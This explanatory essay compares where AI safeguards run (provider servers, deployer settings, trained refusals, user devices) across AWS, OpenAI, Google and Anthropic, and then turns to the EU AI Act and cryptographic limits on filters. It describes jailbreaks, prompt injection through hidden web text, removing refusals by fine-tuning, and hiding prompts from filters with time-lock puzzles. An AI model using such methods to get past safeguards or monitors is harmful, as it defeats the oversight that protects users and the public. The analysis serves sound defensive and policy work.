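# Where to enforce AI safeguards: on the provider's servers or on the user's side, and how deployed systems have been manipulated

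## What the safeguards are, where they run and who controls them

AI safeguards are measures that block, limit or record harmful use of an AI system. A chatbot refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is one example, and a company closing the account of a customer who keeps asking is another. Commercial language models usually have several safeguards, and where each one runs strongly affects whom it can stop. Some run on servers that the user cannot reach, while others are in an app, a settings menu or a model file on the user's own computer, where the user can alter or delete them.

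The provider is the company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that runs a model and offers access to it. The deployer is the business or developer that builds a product on the model, and the user is the person who types into that product. A server-side safeguard, which engineers also call backend enforcement, runs on machines that the user cannot alter. A user-side control is a safeguard that the user can change or remove because it runs on the user's machine or is a setting the user controls. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Other models stay on the provider's servers and customers send requests to them, an arrangement that policy researchers call structured access.

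### The path of a request

Suppose a customer asks the assistant in a bank's phone app about a loan. The app may run its own checks on the phone, such as comparing the request with a list of forbidden words. But the customer owns the phone and can, with some skill, alter the app or send requests without it, so these checks are user-side controls even though the bank wrote them.

The bank's server comes next. It holds the login record, can refuse messages from a customer who sends too many, and puts a system prompt before the customer's text. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as to discuss only the bank's own products. The bank, but not the customer, can change all of this at any time.

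Some products have no such server in the middle. Google offers developers a kit for calling its Gemini models directly from a phone or web app. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes filters that run on Google's servers, with thresholds that the developer sets in the app's code. If that code runs on the user's phone, a user who can tamper with the app could in principle change the thresholds too.

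Providers usually have a classifier examine the text before the model answers. This is a separate program, often a smaller model, that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs such checks in Bedrock, its service for renting models from several companies. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks the input against all the deployer's rules at the same time. If any rule flags the input, the service sends the deployer's app a preset message and discards the model's run.

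A request that passes goes to the model, where the system prompt and the model's trained refusals act as further safeguards. The developer trains the model to tend to decline certain requests, whatever app it serves. Both safeguards influence what the model is likely to write, and a cleverly worded request can counteract them. The deployer can change the system prompt, but changing the trained refusals requires fine-tuning, which is further training that alters a finished model's behaviour. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that filters instead form a barrier around the model without changing its behaviour, and that the model gets no feedback when a filter deletes an answer.

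The answer then goes through an output check, often by the same kind of classifier. AWS replaces an offending answer with the preset message or masks the sensitive parts, such as an account number. Every such check blocks some harmless requests or answers, which are called false positives. OpenAI warns deployers that its moderation classifier can flag even a model's refusal, because the refusal may discuss the harmful subject.

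An assistant that can also act through tools, such as by sending mail or running programs, is an agent, and it needs a further layer of safeguards that sets which tools it may use and how. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places controls at every stage of an agent's work: filters on what it reads, a check of its plan against fixed constraints, permission gates and sandboxes (environments where a program can run without affecting the rest of the system) where it acts, a search for anomalies afterwards, and tamper-evident logs throughout. The deployer controls most of this layer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as of May 22, 2026, and found that only OpenAI supplied a ready-made sandbox for agents; the other three gave guidance and left customers to build their own. In the bank's case, the most dependable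 check may be a conventional limit in the system that holds the accounts, which can refuse a transfer above a certain sum whatever the model has written.

The last safeguard is account monitoring, which covers many requests together. It matters because a user can split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. The provider controls the monitoring, but it depends on records that some customers can limit. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default but offers a mode that keeps none, and that Google's standard period is 90 days.

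### Who might attack, and from where

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it. Different attackers can reach different points, and five kinds of attacker matter here.

The user is the most familiar source of manipulation. Users can type anything and can alter whatever runs on their own devices. Their typical method is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should stop. In a harmless example, a homework tutor's system prompt allows hints but no solutions. A pupil jailbreaks the tutor by asking it to play a quiz-show host who reads out the answers.

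A third party can also attack the user through prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads and then follows, although they come from neither the user nor the deployer. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize a web page about gardening. The page's owner has added white text on a white background telling any AI reader to finish with a joke about turnips, and the summary does. This works because, as Qi and colleagues put it, such text blurs the boundary between data and instructions. A planted line that would only spoil a chatbot's summary can cause an agent to take an action.

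Ansari classifies prompt injection as an attack by the user, but it is better treated separately from jailbreaking when deciding where to place safeguards. A user attempting a jailbreak will remove a safeguard if they can reach it. The victim of a prompt injection wants the safeguard to work, so one on the victim's own machine, such as a request for confirmation before an agent sends a payment, can help.

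The deployer may be hostile or careless. It writes the system prompt, sets the adjustable filters and decides what to do when a classifier raises a flag, so it can undo any protection that depends on those choices. Someone who retrains the model attacks the refusals inside it. The last of the five is an insider at the provider, who might switch off a filter, read customers' logs or copy the weights. Ansari's scheme has no insider, and its nearest role is the model's developer. For that role, Ansari judged 45 of 60 combinations of mechanism and attacker strength to be not applicable, since controls on the use of a model are mostly not aimed at the people who build it. Moving safeguards to the provider's servers takes control of them away from users and puts more trust in the provider's staff.

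### Five placements

A safeguard can run at four places along a request's path, and protected hardware on the user's device is a possible fifth.

| Placement | Typical safeguards | Who can change them | Whom they do not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's servers | Input and output classifiers, account suspension | The provider; the deployer, where the provider makes a setting adjustable | An insider; anyone who runs a copy of the model elsewhere |
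| The deployer's servers | System prompt, login and rate limits, tool permissions | The deployer | A hostile or careless deployer |
| The trained model itself | Refusals learned in training | Whoever can retrain the weights | Someone who retrains the model; a user with a working jailbreak |
| Protected hardware on the user's device | A model and its filter sealed in an isolated part of the chip | The maker, through signed updates | Someone able to break the hardware or steal the signing keys |
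| Software or settings the user controls | Checks in an app, a filter installed beside an open-weight model, a menu option | The user | The user |

Trained refusals are the easiest of these safeguards to misclassify, because they are part of the model's weights and move with them. While the model stays on the provider's servers, they look like a server-side safeguard, since users can't edit them. Once a provider publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, the refusals become a user-side control on someone else's machine, and fine-tuning can remove them, as later experiments show. The provider's classifiers and account bans stay on its servers and can't restrict how the copy is used.

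Ansari makes the same distinction when classifying what survives retraining. Behaviour trained into the weights does not survive. Permission gates and sandboxes in the software around the model can, unless the attacker also controls that software. The retrainer has no control over a separate moderation classifier, a rate limit or an account suspension, provided that the retrained model still runs on the provider's platform. This is the case when some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer changes the model's behaviour without holding the weights, and the outside checks remain in place.

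A trusted execution environment would, in principle, give a model on a user's device some of the safety of a server. It is an isolated part of a processor that can prove cryptographically which code it is running. Ansari rates the technique as near-term for AI services. The components are on sale, but none of the four providers offers it at the point where customers send their requests. The rating applies to data centres and is little guide to phones and laptops, where the person whom the safeguard should restrain has the chip in hand and unlimited time with it.

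Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of models show how much the attacker's position matters. Ansari judged thirteen adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with medium resources, and three against a user with the means of a state. None was adequate against a deployer with the means of a state, mainly because such a deployer can run a model on its own machines, away from the platform that the controls depend on. Output filtering did well only against the weakest users and the weakest deployers. Ansari alone made these judgements, from documentation and without attacking the products. A second rater checked a sample of Ansari's ratings of readiness for use, but not these ratings. The order of difficulty is still plausible, and it follows from who controls which machine.

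### Four providers' designs

The large providers share control with their deployers in quite different ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps the most control. According to Ansari, it enforces its usage policy on its own servers, signals refusals to the deployer's software in a fixed format, and can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. Ansari calls the design opaque. Deployers can tell that a safeguard has acted but have no threshold to adjust, which also makes the safeguard hard for outsiders to assess.

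AWS leaves far more to the deployer. On Bedrock, the deployer builds a guardrail from the parts listed in AWS's *Create your guardrail*: filters of adjustable strength for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and "prompt attacks" (which covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections), along with forbidden topics and words, masking of personal data, and checks of an answer against its sources. The guardrail applies when the deployer's software names it in the request. The deployer can also mark which part of the input to check, leaving search results and conversation history, for example, unchecked. This is convenient and may reduce false positives, but text planted by a third party would arrive in the search results.

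Within a company, the person who writes an app and the person responsible for its safety are often different people, and AWS has given the second more control. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes access rules that let administrators have Bedrock reject any request that does not use a particular guardrail. Since April 2026, administrators can also impose a guardrail on every account in an organization from a single point, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). Member accounts cannot modify it, and where several guardrails overlap, the strictest rule applies. A draft guide from that January, AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), advises administrators to make the system ignore the partial-checking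 marks, because member accounts can otherwise use them to get around the guardrail, but the sample policy printed beside that advice has the system honour the marks.

OpenAI runs two layers of safeguards, only one of which is optional for deployers. The optional layer is a free moderation service that scores text and images for harm. Deployers can call it separately or, in the current version, request scores along with the model's answer. The model still generates its answer as usual, and OpenAI tells deployers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. Nothing happens to a flagged answer unless the deployer's software acts on the flag. The service's thirteen categories include harassment and graphic violence, but none is specifically for jailbreaks or prompt injection.

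OpenAI runs the other layer itself, and Ansari's short label for the company's design, a "free dedicated classifier endpoint", omits it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers introduced with GPT-5 to find and halt hazardous information. These run wholly on OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI relies on the deployer to tell users apart. The deployer does this by sending a safety identifier, a code that shows which of its users made a request without giving the name. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks that identifier from further GPT-5 requests. It says it cannot at present unblock one, so a user flagged by mistake stays blocked. It also asks deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers but does not require them. If a deployer sends none and OpenAI's systems detect suspicious cybersecurity activity above a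 threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organization.

Google combines adjustable filters with others that nobody outside the company can switch off. Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories for which deployers can set a filter threshold: harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. From Gemini 2.5 onward, these filters are all off by default because Google considers the models safe enough by themselves for most uses. A deployer who keeps the defaults therefore relies on the model's trained refusals and the fixed filters. Google's guides describe the fixed filters differently. All of them list child safety, the guide for cloud customers adds personal data, and the guide for app developers also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

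In the Gemini API, the interface most developers use, Google's adjustable filters block text based on how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. A request with a small chance of being catastrophic can therefore score lower than a crude insult. The cloud version uses both probability and severity by default.

Providers also differ in how they deliver fixes. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails itself, so customers get a fix for a new kind of attack without doing anything. Google does not update the adjustable filter of a model version it has already released, so an improvement may have to wait for the next version. OpenAI keeps upgrading its moderation model and warns that deployers who set their own cut-offs may have to recalibrate them. All four designs would satisfy a law that simply required "output filtering", even though in one of them the deployer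 can ignore the result and in another the adjustable part starts switched off. Ansari concludes that a regulator who wants to mandate filtering has to specify which architecture they mean.

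## The argument for keeping safeguards on the provider's servers, and the objections

The case for server-side safeguards is older than language models and rests on four premises:

1. Whoever controls a machine can change what runs on it.
2. Some users will remove a safeguard that restricts them.
3. A safeguard on the provider's servers is out of those users' reach.
4. The provider can update a server-side safeguard at any time, see how people try to get past it, and withdraw access from those who misuse the model.

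If these hold, a provider that wants to restrict its users should do so on its own servers. This conclusion applies only to safeguards that restrict the user, and it is about where they run, not how well they work. A user who cannot delete a classifier may still find wording it misses, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

### Checks on the user's machine

Software engineers knew well before chatbots that people can change what runs on their own machines. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of common software weaknesses. One entry, *CWE-602*, covers products in which the server relies on the client (the program on the user's side) for a check that should protect the server. An attacker can alter the client so that it skips the check.

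In the entry's example, a server accepts one command to log a user in and another to change the address on an account. The client asks for the password, sends the login command, and sends the address change only if the login succeeds. The server changes the address of whichever account the second command names, without checking that the user has logged in to it. Someone who removes the login step from their copy of the client can therefore change any customer's address. MITRE recommends repeating on the server every security check that the client performs.

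Established manufacturers have also made the mistake of relying on the client for security. MITRE cites OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in ten vendors' industrial control products, a type of product that power and water utilities often use. Several of the vendors had left authentication to the client.

The AI counterpart is an app that screens questions on the phone and sends them to a server that will answer anything. In the bank example, the bank's server or the provider's should run another check in case a customer gets around the app's list of forbidden words.

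MITRE still sees three uses for client-side checks. They give honest users quick feedback on whether their input is valid, and they slightly reduce the server's workload. They can also help detect attacks, because a message that an unaltered client would have rejected suggests someone has tampered with the client. A bank could therefore keep the word list in its app and treat any forbidden word that reaches its server as a warning.

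CWE-602 is a design rule, and MITRE gives no measurements of how common the weakness is. The rule also concerns checks with a definite answer, such as whether a password is correct. A classifier instead estimates whether a request is harmful, and it is sometimes wrong whichever machine it runs on. The entry is therefore good evidence that users can remove a check from their own machines, but not that an AI filter on the server will work.

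### Structured access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) developed the argument for AI models. A trained model is both a file that people can read, copy and alter and a tool that they can use. Developers who publish the weights give people both, but those who keep the weights on a server can let people use the model without giving them the file. Similarly, laboratories that print DNA to order give customers the sequence without the machine, and they can first screen each order for anything that might help to make a biological weapon.

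Structured access needs two sets of controls. *Use controls* determine who may use the system and for what. Some are in the software, such as trained refusals or a filter on outputs, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. A developer who does not want a model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want it for that purpose. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building their own copy. They include keeping the weights and training code private, protecting them from theft, and capping the number of queries so that a customer cannot easily train an imitation on the model's answers.

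Shevlane prefers the cloud largely because procedures work better there. OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, outright (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case (posts for social media). A filter would have trouble applying those rules, since a paragraph of spam and a paragraph of honest advertising can look alike. A provider that sees an account's whole traffic has more evidence, and can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. It can also change the rules later, retract a capability that turns out to be dangerous, or give some customers more access than others. Google now does something similar on its cloud, where, according to Ansari, customers must explicitly consent before using certain advanced models and Google has set procedures for revoking access.

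Withholding only part of a model is a poor substitute for keeping all of it on the provider's servers. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the code needed to generate replies. Anyone who found a replacement for that code online had the complete system. Shevlane concludes that no amount of disclosure limits users to beneficial uses, because anyone with enough information to use the model at all can use it for anything. Developers also cannot take the information back or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

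Licence terms have also had limited effect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Nobody knows what share of users would remove a safeguard that got in their way, but even a small share could matter, because once one skilled person has stripped the refusals from an open-weight model and published the result, everyone else can download it. Such copies are freely available, according to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum.

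### When another model will do

A server-side safeguard matters less if the user can get the same help elsewhere. If a hosted model refuses a request, the user may download an open-weight model of similar ability and try the request on their own computer. Whether this defeats the argument for server-side safeguards depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when the institute estimated it at around three months. Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

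The lag varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The leading open-weight model in that field was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to an August 2025 finding on the same list, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Someone with only a home computer may therefore wait longer for that performance than someone who can rent a large server.

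These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post calls its data imperfect and warns that private testers may run open-weight models through outside services that degrade the models' performance, which would exaggerate the gap. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, criticises both Epoch AI's index and a comparison by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, for testing models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding software that developers train them to use. A lag of three to eight months, depending on the task, seems a fair estimate.

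A lag of a few months still has some value. While only closed models have a capability, providers can watch how people try to misuse it, and defenders can use it first. The lag helps most when the danger shrinks with time, as when software makers can repair the flaws a model finds. It helps much less with knowledge that stays dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. Even with software, defenders can have little time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

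Server placement therefore protects the public mainly from capabilities that the newest closed models have and open-weight models lack. For older capabilities, a provider's filter still stops casual users and keeps the provider's own product from being used for harm, but a determined user can switch to an open-weight model. The protection also depends on other companies' restraint. Özcan and colleagues note that one developer can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

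### Reading private conversations

Keeping a model on a server lets the provider see how people use it, which is an advantage but also a serious privacy problem, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages. Ansari points out that oversight of training concerns a company's computation, while oversight of use concerns an individual's question. In law, monitoring each query is closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unsettled whether privacy law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, permits monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need, and the answer varies by country.

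Shevlane replies that providers can monitor use in ways that preserve privacy, and cites work on "structured transparency", which aims to reveal one fact while keeping the rest hidden. The standard illustration is a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. A classifier that flags dangerous requests and keeps no record of harmless ones would work in much the same way. But a dog sometimes signals at a harmless bag, and someone has to open the bag to discover the mistake. Likewise, a provider must either have a person read some flagged conversations or leave innocent users blocked by false positives.

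The objection applies more strongly to account monitoring than to a filter that checks one request at a time. Such a filter needs no stored history, and it reads text the user has already sent to the provider. Account monitoring is more intrusive because it stores conversations and compares them. OpenAI's mode without stored logs gives customers more privacy but makes it much harder for OpenAI to notice a harmful project spread over many requests.

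Protected hardware could ease this conflict by running the check where not even the provider's staff can read the text. Ansari considers this possible in principle but notes that no legal framework yet requires it. Banks already examine customers' transactions and report suspicious ones under rules that more than 200 jurisdictions follow, so large-scale checks by private companies are practicable. However, people may accept such checks on their payments and still object to them on their conversations. Those who want complete privacy from the provider have to run a model themselves, and the provider's safeguards then no longer apply.

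### Who sets the rules

Structured access gives AI companies much control over what other people may do. Google's Vision service, one of Shevlane's early examples, recognized the faces of only certain celebrities, and Google decided which customers could use the feature. OpenAI cannot unblock some of the users it blocks by mistake. Critics may reasonably doubt that a company with products to sell will make such decisions well or explain them.

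Shevlane accepts that the concern is real but denies that publishing the weights would solve it. He borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld between a freedom, which lets people act as they like, and a power, which lets them change the rules for others. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it but no power over how their neighbours, their employer or the police use it. If a city later agreed that nobody should use a certain model for face recognition, it would have no technical way to enforce the agreement on people who already had the weights.

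Shevlane also doubts that wide access makes power more equal. Anyone can buy handcuffs, yet their availability mostly helps the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Many AI tools may similarly be most useful to those who already have money, data or legal authority. An employee, for example, cannot put the boss under AI surveillance. A provider could also refuse to serve a government that wanted such tools for repression.

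This is a good argument against equating open release with democracy, but it is an incomplete defence of the present arrangement, because the customer of a hosted model has neither the freedom nor the power. The freedom is also valuable. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model does not have to worry that the provider will change the rules or end its access. Shevlane acknowledges that his case depends on somebody other than the provider having influence over the rules. He suggests that governments or independent bodies set standards for access, and that companies be required to let outside researchers study their models. He also proposes a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use what. Small laboratories would benefit most, since they often cannot afford to run their own secure service.

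Little of this existed when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025. They found no common standard for releasing advanced models, and no way for outsiders to verify that companies follow their own safety frameworks. Companies do sometimes share control. For example, when customers send pictures to Anthropic's models through Google's cloud, Google runs its own classifier to detect images of child abuse, in addition to whatever Anthropic does. This lets a second company block harmful uses without giving the public any say.

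### Systems that must work offline

A self-driving car cannot wait for a server's response before braking, and it may be out of range when it has to brake. Shevlane cites such cars as the case where developers have to put the model and its safeguards on a machine that somebody else owns.

He lists three ways to make a local model harder to tamper with:

- The developer can train a smaller model to imitate the original, which hides the original's structure and leaves a model less suited to fine-tuning.
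- The developer can add weights that make no difference while they stay as they are but ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them.
- The developer can encrypt the weights, so that the model works properly only with a secret key, which a protected chip may hold.

A developer can also put the software in hardware that is difficult to open, or issue licence keys that expire. None of these measures lets the developer see how people use the model, and a motivated attacker may still get past them. Shevlane calls local protection "an uphill struggle".

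The offline objection is sound, but it applies only to systems that must act within moments or far from a network, and few chatbots are among them. The bank's assistant needs a connection to move money anyway. Even a car can divide the work, with braking and steering limits on board while the maker's server handles updates and checks for altered software whenever the car reconnects. The owner could still break the on-board safeguard, so the designer aims to make tampering difficult and easy to notice instead of putting the safeguard out of reach.

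Other models run on the user's device for convenience, such as the video-effects models that phones often store. Changing one of these is unlikely to harm anyone but the owner, so it hardly matters that the owner can remove the safeguards.

### Whom the safeguard protects

This suggests a rule that settles many cases. A safeguard that protects other people from the user should not depend on the user's cooperation, but the user may control one that protects the user, because the user has a reason to keep it. CWE-602 fits this rule. It covers only client-side checks meant to protect the server, so it does not apply to a program that warns its owner about a suspicious attachment.

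Blocking help with making a nerve agent protects strangers, so that safeguard belongs on the provider's server. A setting that hides violent stories from an adult who dislikes them protects only that adult, who should be able to switch it off. That setting can stay on the user's own computer, and so can the prompt that asks the user to confirm an AI agent's payment.

Many safeguards, however, protect both the user and other people. If hidden instructions in a web page take over someone's mail agent, the agent may send fraudulent messages to everyone in the address book. A confirmation prompt would protect those people too, but an owner who finds it annoying may turn it off without thinking of them. A limit on bulk sending at the mail provider would cover that risk and leave the prompt under the owner's control. With advice about self-harm, the person whom a safeguard protects may want to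 remove it just when it matters, so protecting the user is not always sufficient reason to let the user turn it off.

Parental controls are the hardest common case because they involve three parties. The child needs the protection but is also the person most likely to remove it, the parent has the authority to set the control, and the provider has the means to enforce it. If the control exists only in an app on the child's phone, the child can remove it by reinstalling the app. If the provider stores it on a server and ties it to the child's account, it survives reinstallation, but the child can open another account with a false date of birth.

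Device-level age signals are meant to close that gap. A parent enters the child's age once in the phone's operating system, which then sends each app the user's age band. A new account on the same phone gets the same band. But the signal comes from a device in the user's hands, and a modified phone could report that the child is an adult. MITRE recommends integrity checks and strong authentication where a server has to trust a client to some degree. For age signals, the maker of the operating system could sign the signal cryptographically so that the provider can detect a forgery. The child could still borrow an adult's phone or use an old computer that sends no signal.

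A provider can instead verify ages itself. Ansari notes that Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company, in defined circumstances, to verify age and to collect identity documents and biometric data. Such checks are harder for a child to evade, but they may require adults to hand over sensitive documents to prove their age.

Shevlane compares regulating access to AI with laws that forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. The comparison suggests a division of labour in which the parent's device supplies the user's age and the provider's server, like the shop, refuses restricted content to minors. Some teenagers will get past the check, as they do in shops. That may be tolerable for content that is merely unsuitable for them, provided that the safeguards protecting other people apply to every account.

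### How Ansari rated twenty mechanisms

The argument so far has been about hostile users, but the deployer can be hostile too. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, a single-author preprint of September 2026, examines both cases. Ansari started with 27 candidate mechanisms and kept those that at least one academic paper explained and for which the providers' documentation showed either a product or an informative absence of one. Merging those that overlapped left twenty. Six monitor use, seven verify that reports about a model are true, and seven enforce limits.

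Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale and found that fifteen had a commercial basis already in use. Two were two to three years away, two needed perhaps five to ten years of research, and one was speculative. A mechanism can have a commercial basis without being a finished safeguard. For example, counting the tokens (pieces of text) in each request for billing qualifies as a commercial basis because a regulator could build on the count.

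The ratings against attackers cover twelve kinds of attacker, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the model's developer, the deployer, the user and someone who retrains the model. Each of the 240 ratings is adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. In doubtful cases Ansari chose the worse rating, but two other conventions mostly made the ratings more favorable. Where providers' designs differed, Ansari usually rated the most protective one, and Ansari assumed that any feature not yet on sale soon would be. The results describe what a regulator could demand from providers better than the protection people have now.

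Against a deployer with the resources of a state, Ansari rated seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partial. Two of the three rely on cryptography: proof from protected hardware of which code is running, and signatures on an agent's tool calls. Such a deployer cannot easily forge these, but it might steal the keys. The third is rate limiting, which still has some effect if the deployer needs the provider's platform to reach commercial scale. Weaker deployers are easier to control. Ansari gave eleven adequate ratings across all levels of deployer strength, and seven of them were for enforcement mechanisms against the weakest deployers.

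The figures look more precise than they are. The second rater, an engineer from outside the field, checked readiness for only seven mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. The agreement score was 0.74 on a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, but it falls to 0.53 if small disagreements count as much as large ones. Nobody re-rated the 240 judgements. Ansari confirmed the providers' features by keyword searches of their documents, including an AWS guide of about 4,800 pages, without reading them in full.

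Ansari also doubts one of the more favorable results, in which reports of capability tests were rated adequate against anyone who retrains a model. That person could skip the test or submit a different model.

The finding about state deployers does not depend much on these details. It mostly follows from the first premise of the case for servers, since a state that runs the model itself controls the machine, so it is a weak independent test of that case. For the same reason, the commercial controls Ansari counted do not apply to an ordinary person running an open-weight model at home.

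### What European law requires

A legislature could prescribe where safeguards must run. The EU's AI Act, which Özcan and colleagues describe as one of the most comprehensive approaches, does not specify a location in either of the two articles most relevant to the question.

Article 15 covers high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The bank's assistant would therefore be covered if it assessed the loan application. As adopted in 2024, the article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must also resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, including through inputs designed to make a model err. A customer who manipulates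 the bank's system would plausibly count as such a third party, but the bank, as the deployer, would not. A filter on a server or tamper-resistant hardware in a device could help meet the requirement to resist manipulation.

These duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as credit scoring. For high-risk systems embedded in products, Leaseurope gives the date as 2 August 2028.

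Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The article's duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it themselves, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. This last duty comes closest to addressing where safeguards should run, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's server-side safeguards. But the article does not forbid providers from publishing the weights.

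Ansari criticizes the Act for basing its threshold on training while ignoring the computation used to run the model. The criticism of the threshold is correct, but the duties to reduce risks and report incidents continue after release. These duties are harder to fulfil for an open-weight model because its provider cannot see most of its use. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models reflects this difficulty. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Article 55 therefore allows a provider to place safeguards on its own servers or on the user's side, but a provider that publishes the weights has to reduce the risks before release.

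## What mathematical results say about filters outside the model

Users cannot delete a filter that runs on the provider's server, but the filter can still misclassify a prompt or answer. Several computer scientists have tried to prove to what extent such mistakes are unavoidable. Their results concern external filters, which check a model's prompts or answers without access to its weights or inner workings. AWS's guardrails and OpenAI's moderation service are external in this sense even though they run on servers, and so is a list of forbidden words in a phone app.

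### A fast filter around an untrusted model

The main results come from cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a setting with three parts:

- A powerful model that nobody has shown to be safe. Some prompts make it produce harmful answers.
- A prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. Its designers can send the model test questions while they train the filter, but they cannot look inside the model.
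- A source of innocent prompts, such as the questions of honest users. The prompts must be varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through. Otherwise a filter that blocked everything would count as a success.

The difference in speed is realistic, because a filter as large as the model would add a lot of cost and delay to every request. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the same work, gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters (another word for weights), far fewer than the leading models. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, adds two theoretical reasons. If a filter could match the model's abilities, people could use the filter in place of the untrusted model. They would also have to make sure the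 filter itself was safe, which is the original problem again.

Theorem 1 states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of generating malicious prompts that make the model produce harmful answers. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these malicious prompts from the innocent ones. The model answers almost every innocent prompt as an ordinary model would, so testers who ask it everyday questions would notice nothing wrong.

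### How a time-lock puzzle hides a request

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares it to a box that nobody can open before a chosen time.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard design for time-lock puzzles in 1996. The puzzle's maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a number n. The solver squares a given starting number, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this with each new remainder a fixed number of times. The last remainder is the key to the message.

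For example, the primes 7 and 11 give n = 77. With a starting number of 2 and ten squarings, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16, which is the key. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. The maker can skip them, because anyone who knows the primes can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16, the same key.

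Anyone can factor 77 into 7 and 11, but nobody knows a practical way to factor n when its primes are hundreds of digits long. Everyone except the maker, who knows the primes, therefore has to do the squarings one after another. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring starts from the result of the previous one. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle with a 616-digit n and about 80 trillion squarings, designed to take about 35 years.

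An example with invented numbers illustrates how this defeats a fast filter. Suppose that a model has time for 1,000,000 squarings per request and its filter has time for 1,000. An attacker hides a message in a puzzle that takes 1,000,000 squarings to solve. The model can finish the calculation and read the message. The filter can do only a thousandth of the work, which doesn't reveal part of the message because the number it reaches looks as random as the one it started from. The attacker needs very little computing to make the puzzle, thanks to the shortcut.

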